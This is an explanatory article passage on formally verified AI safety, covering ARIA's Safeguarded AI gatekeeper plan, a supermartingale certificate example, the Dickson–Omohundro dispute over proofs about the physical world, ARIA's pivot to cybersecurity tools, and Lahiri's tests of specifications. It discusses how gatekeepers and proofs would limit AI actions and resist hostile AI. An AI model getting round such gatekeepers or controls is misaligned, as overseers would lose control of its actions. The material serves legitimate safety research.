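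Dalrymple was also the first director of ARIA's programme and built it around this framework. In the programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that the usual safety tests give little confidence when they find no problems, because they cover a finite set of prompts, and users will think of others or combine the model with software that nobody tested. Dalrymple instead wanted a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI act only within proved limits. Language models would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and help train a smaller network that is easier to verify.

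According to the thesis, the specification has to describe the world because a property of inputs and outputs alone can express robustness, but not any physical kind of safety. One suggested specification limits the probability that the AI's controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

### A certificate for a power reserve

A toy example shows what a certificate could look like. An AI manages a reserve of electricity. In the world model, the reserve grows by one unit each minute with probability 2/3 and shrinks by one with probability 1/3, and a blackout occurs if it reaches zero. The specification is that the chance of ever having a blackout is at most one in a million. The AI proposes to start with 20 units and supplies the function V(r) = (1/2)ʳ, where r is the size of the reserve.

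The checker has two facts to confirm. V is 1 when the reserve is empty, and until then its average value never rises from one minute to the next:

2/3 · (1/2)ʳ⁺¹ + 1/3 · (1/2)ʳ⁻¹ = (1/3 + 2/3) · (1/2)ʳ = (1/2)ʳ.

V starts at (1/2)²⁰, slightly less than one in a million, so its average can never be higher than that. Each run that ends in a blackout counts as 1 in the average, so the probability of a blackout is also less than one in a million. For a realistic grid, finding such a function might take a powerful AI, but checking it would be far easier. These functions, called supermartingales, are among the certificates that Dalrymple lists.

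The guarantee depends on the 2/3 being accurate. If the real reserve grows and shrinks with equal probability, it will eventually reach zero, however large it is at the start. The certificate's proof would still be valid, but the model it describes wouldn't match the real grid. For this reason, Dalrymple wanted human experts to audit every world model, software to watch for data that no longer fit the model, and a more cautious backup controller for situations where the main one couldn't be verified.

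The thesis focused on applications that scientists already understand and that stay predictable despite small differences in starting conditions, such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. It had no formula for an honest chatbot. The approach didn't require one because the AI would perform narrow, specified tasks instead of open-ended chat. Dalrymple hoped that governments might eventually agree to use superhuman AI only in this way. By the thesis's rough estimate, that would require the method to be ready within 15 years and to offer more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

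### Dickson and Omohundro on the physical world

Dickson's main objection is that proofs are about symbols rather than the world itself. Engineers used a formal tool to check that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 would not fail because of its own bugs, but the check did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, according to one analysis.

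Biology is harder still. In 2022, a team simulated one deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. To predict from physics what a new virus would do to a person, researchers would need to simulate the person's some 36 trillion cells, possibly for years. They would also need to know the body's initial state. A map of one-millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same detail would take up more than a million petabytes.

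Dickson adds that even a perfect proof about a machine doesn't establish that the machine in front of you is the one in the proof. Someone would have to inspect its circuits for defects and hidden changes, which the user of an online chatbot can't do.

Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday forces, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and design rules based on it. Engineers don't simulate the atoms in a bridge, yet bridges rarely fall down. Others in the discussion objected that these rules come largely from experiments and generous safety margins, and that nobody has derived them from fundamental physics. When someone asked whether Omohundro hoped to prove that a system like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro described a narrower aim than *Provably Safe Systems* might suggest, which was to build infrastructure that AI can't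 attack successfully, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets.

Part of the dispute is about words. Dickson describes the advocates' goal as a guaranteed failure rate of zero, but Dalrymple's thesis required only an upper limit on the probability of harm. A revised version even allowed some estimates that are guaranteed to be correct only in the long run. Both sides accept that a proof needs a model, but they disagree about how much of the world the model must represent for the proof to be useful.

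If the DNA synthesizer's specification is a list of forbidden sequences, proving that the machine never makes them doesn't require simulating a human body. Tegmark and Omohundro's phrase "certain pathogens" fits this version, and Dickson's biological objection has little force against it. But the proof wouldn't stop the machine from making a new pathogen that isn't on the list. Dickson quotes a more ambitious goal from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, to keep the risk of harmful use below a conservative limit for any sequence. That requires predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does in a body, so Dickson's objection is strong against this goal.

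The same gap exists between two programs. A programmer can prove that a web service never reads past the end of its memory. To prove that the service never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, the programmer would need a description of every system it might contact. Proof is therefore much better at protecting a component from the outside world than at preventing it from doing harm there. Omohundro thinks enough protected components would change the outcome of a conflict with hostile AI, but Dickson thinks the worst threats, such as engineered viruses and mass disinformation, would bypass them.

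Both expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and Anthropic's theorems about 123 libraries support this. Dickson doubted that AI would do the same for models of the physical world until it was far more capable than human experts. The theorems don't settle that question, because they describe a program, a chip and an operating system, all of which people designed.

### What ARIA dropped and what replaced it

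ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning part of the gatekeeper. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, according to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In November 2025 it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had each exceeded expectations, so many of the skills the non-profit was supposed to develop would probably emerge without it. Funding a team therefore seemed much less valuable, and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none.

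ARIA next changed the applications part of the programme, for which nine British teams had received funding (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). The teams could finish their projects, but ARIA dropped the planned second round for physical systems such as power grids. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and set out the new plan in May 2026 in a second thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*.

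| | First thesis (2024) | Second thesis (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | A gatekeeper that limits what an AI does | Open-source tools with which AI agents produce proved software, hardware and models |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled, with the money moved to the tools |
| First applications | Grids, supply chains, clinical trials, telecoms | Cybersecurity |
| Wider hope | International agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | A society that is harder to attack |

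An earlier call offered software developers £14.2 million to build the tools, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The tools are supposed to let many AI agents work on one large proof at once. They include a database that can reject changes that lack a valid proof, and interfaces that help people find hidden assumptions in a specification.

Ammann attributes the new plan to the speed of AI progress and the reduced chance of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers. ARIA's programme page *Safeguarded AI* adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. This last reason undermines the original strategy most directly, because a gatekeeper restrains only the people who choose to use it, and an attacker with an openly available model won't use one.

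ARIA has moved its first demonstrations to cybersecurity, where Dickson's objections are weakest because a program and the chip it runs on can be described exactly. It does not give the difficulty of modelling the physical world as a reason for the move, and in its second thesis it still hopes to reach power grids, medical devices and climate models later. The eight cybersecurity projects it has chosen share £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

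The call for these projects, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), accepts that a specification and the list of expected attacks may both be incomplete. It therefore adds a test that no proof assistant provides. In each eight-week cycle, teams build and prove a component for six weeks, an independent team tries to break it for one week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing what went wrong and deciding what to attempt next. The call excludes phishing, badly configured systems and tampering with suppliers. It estimates that the remaining attacks, on the behaviour of code alone, cause 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

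A proof doesn't show that its specification describes the world correctly, as *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* points out. Ammann argues that, in practice, as AI agents produce ever larger proofs, the trust people must place in the system concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, so people most need to read those.

### Testing whether a specification says what its user meant

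Lahiri (2026), of Microsoft Research, asks in *Intent Formalization* how to find out whether a specification is right before relying on it. Lahiri uses "intent formalization" to mean turning what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check, ranging from a few tests to a complete formal description. Even a simple request can be ambiguous. "Remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] may mean keeping one 2, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing both, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A language model will pick one reading and write plausible code for it.

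Only the user knows which reading is right, so Lahiri proposes testing the specification against examples whose correct output the user has confirmed. A specification is sound on these tests if it accepts every correct output. To measure completeness, a program changes the correct outputs into wrong ones and counts how many the specification rejects. A team can do all of this before anyone writes the code being specified.

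In one case, GPT-4 had written a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". The corrected version also requires every shared element to be in the result. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the two versions compare like this:

| Output | Correct? | GPT-4's version | Corrected version |
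|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | yes | accepts | accepts |
| [2] | no | accepts | rejects |
| [] | no | accepts | rejects |
| [2, 3, 5] | no | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | no | rejects | rejects |

GPT-4's version is sound on this test but rejects only two of the four wrong outputs. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Across the evaluation, the automatic measure revealed three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that were contradictory because of copy-and-paste errors. The measure would also expose the fault in the budget theorem `never_overspends`, whose condition accepts any amount of spending.

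A tool called TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs, finds inputs for which they disagree, and prompts the user to say whether a particular result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with the tool. In other work, conditions that language models wrote from descriptions of Java functions caught about one in eight real bugs in a standard collection.

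Most of the evidence comes from short, self-contained functions, and the study was small, with 15 people. Lahiri lists concurrent programs, changes to existing code and specifications with complicated logic among the open problems. The completeness score also depends on which wrong outputs the test includes. If they don't resemble the mistakes people and AI make, a weak specification can score well.

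For a language model's answers, the harder condition is that the user must recognise a correct output. A developer can easily see that [2] is missing an element, but a customer who asks about warfarin doesn't know the answer and so can't tell whether the reply is right. A pharmacist could judge that reply and a thousand others, but no formula would extend those judgements to the next question.
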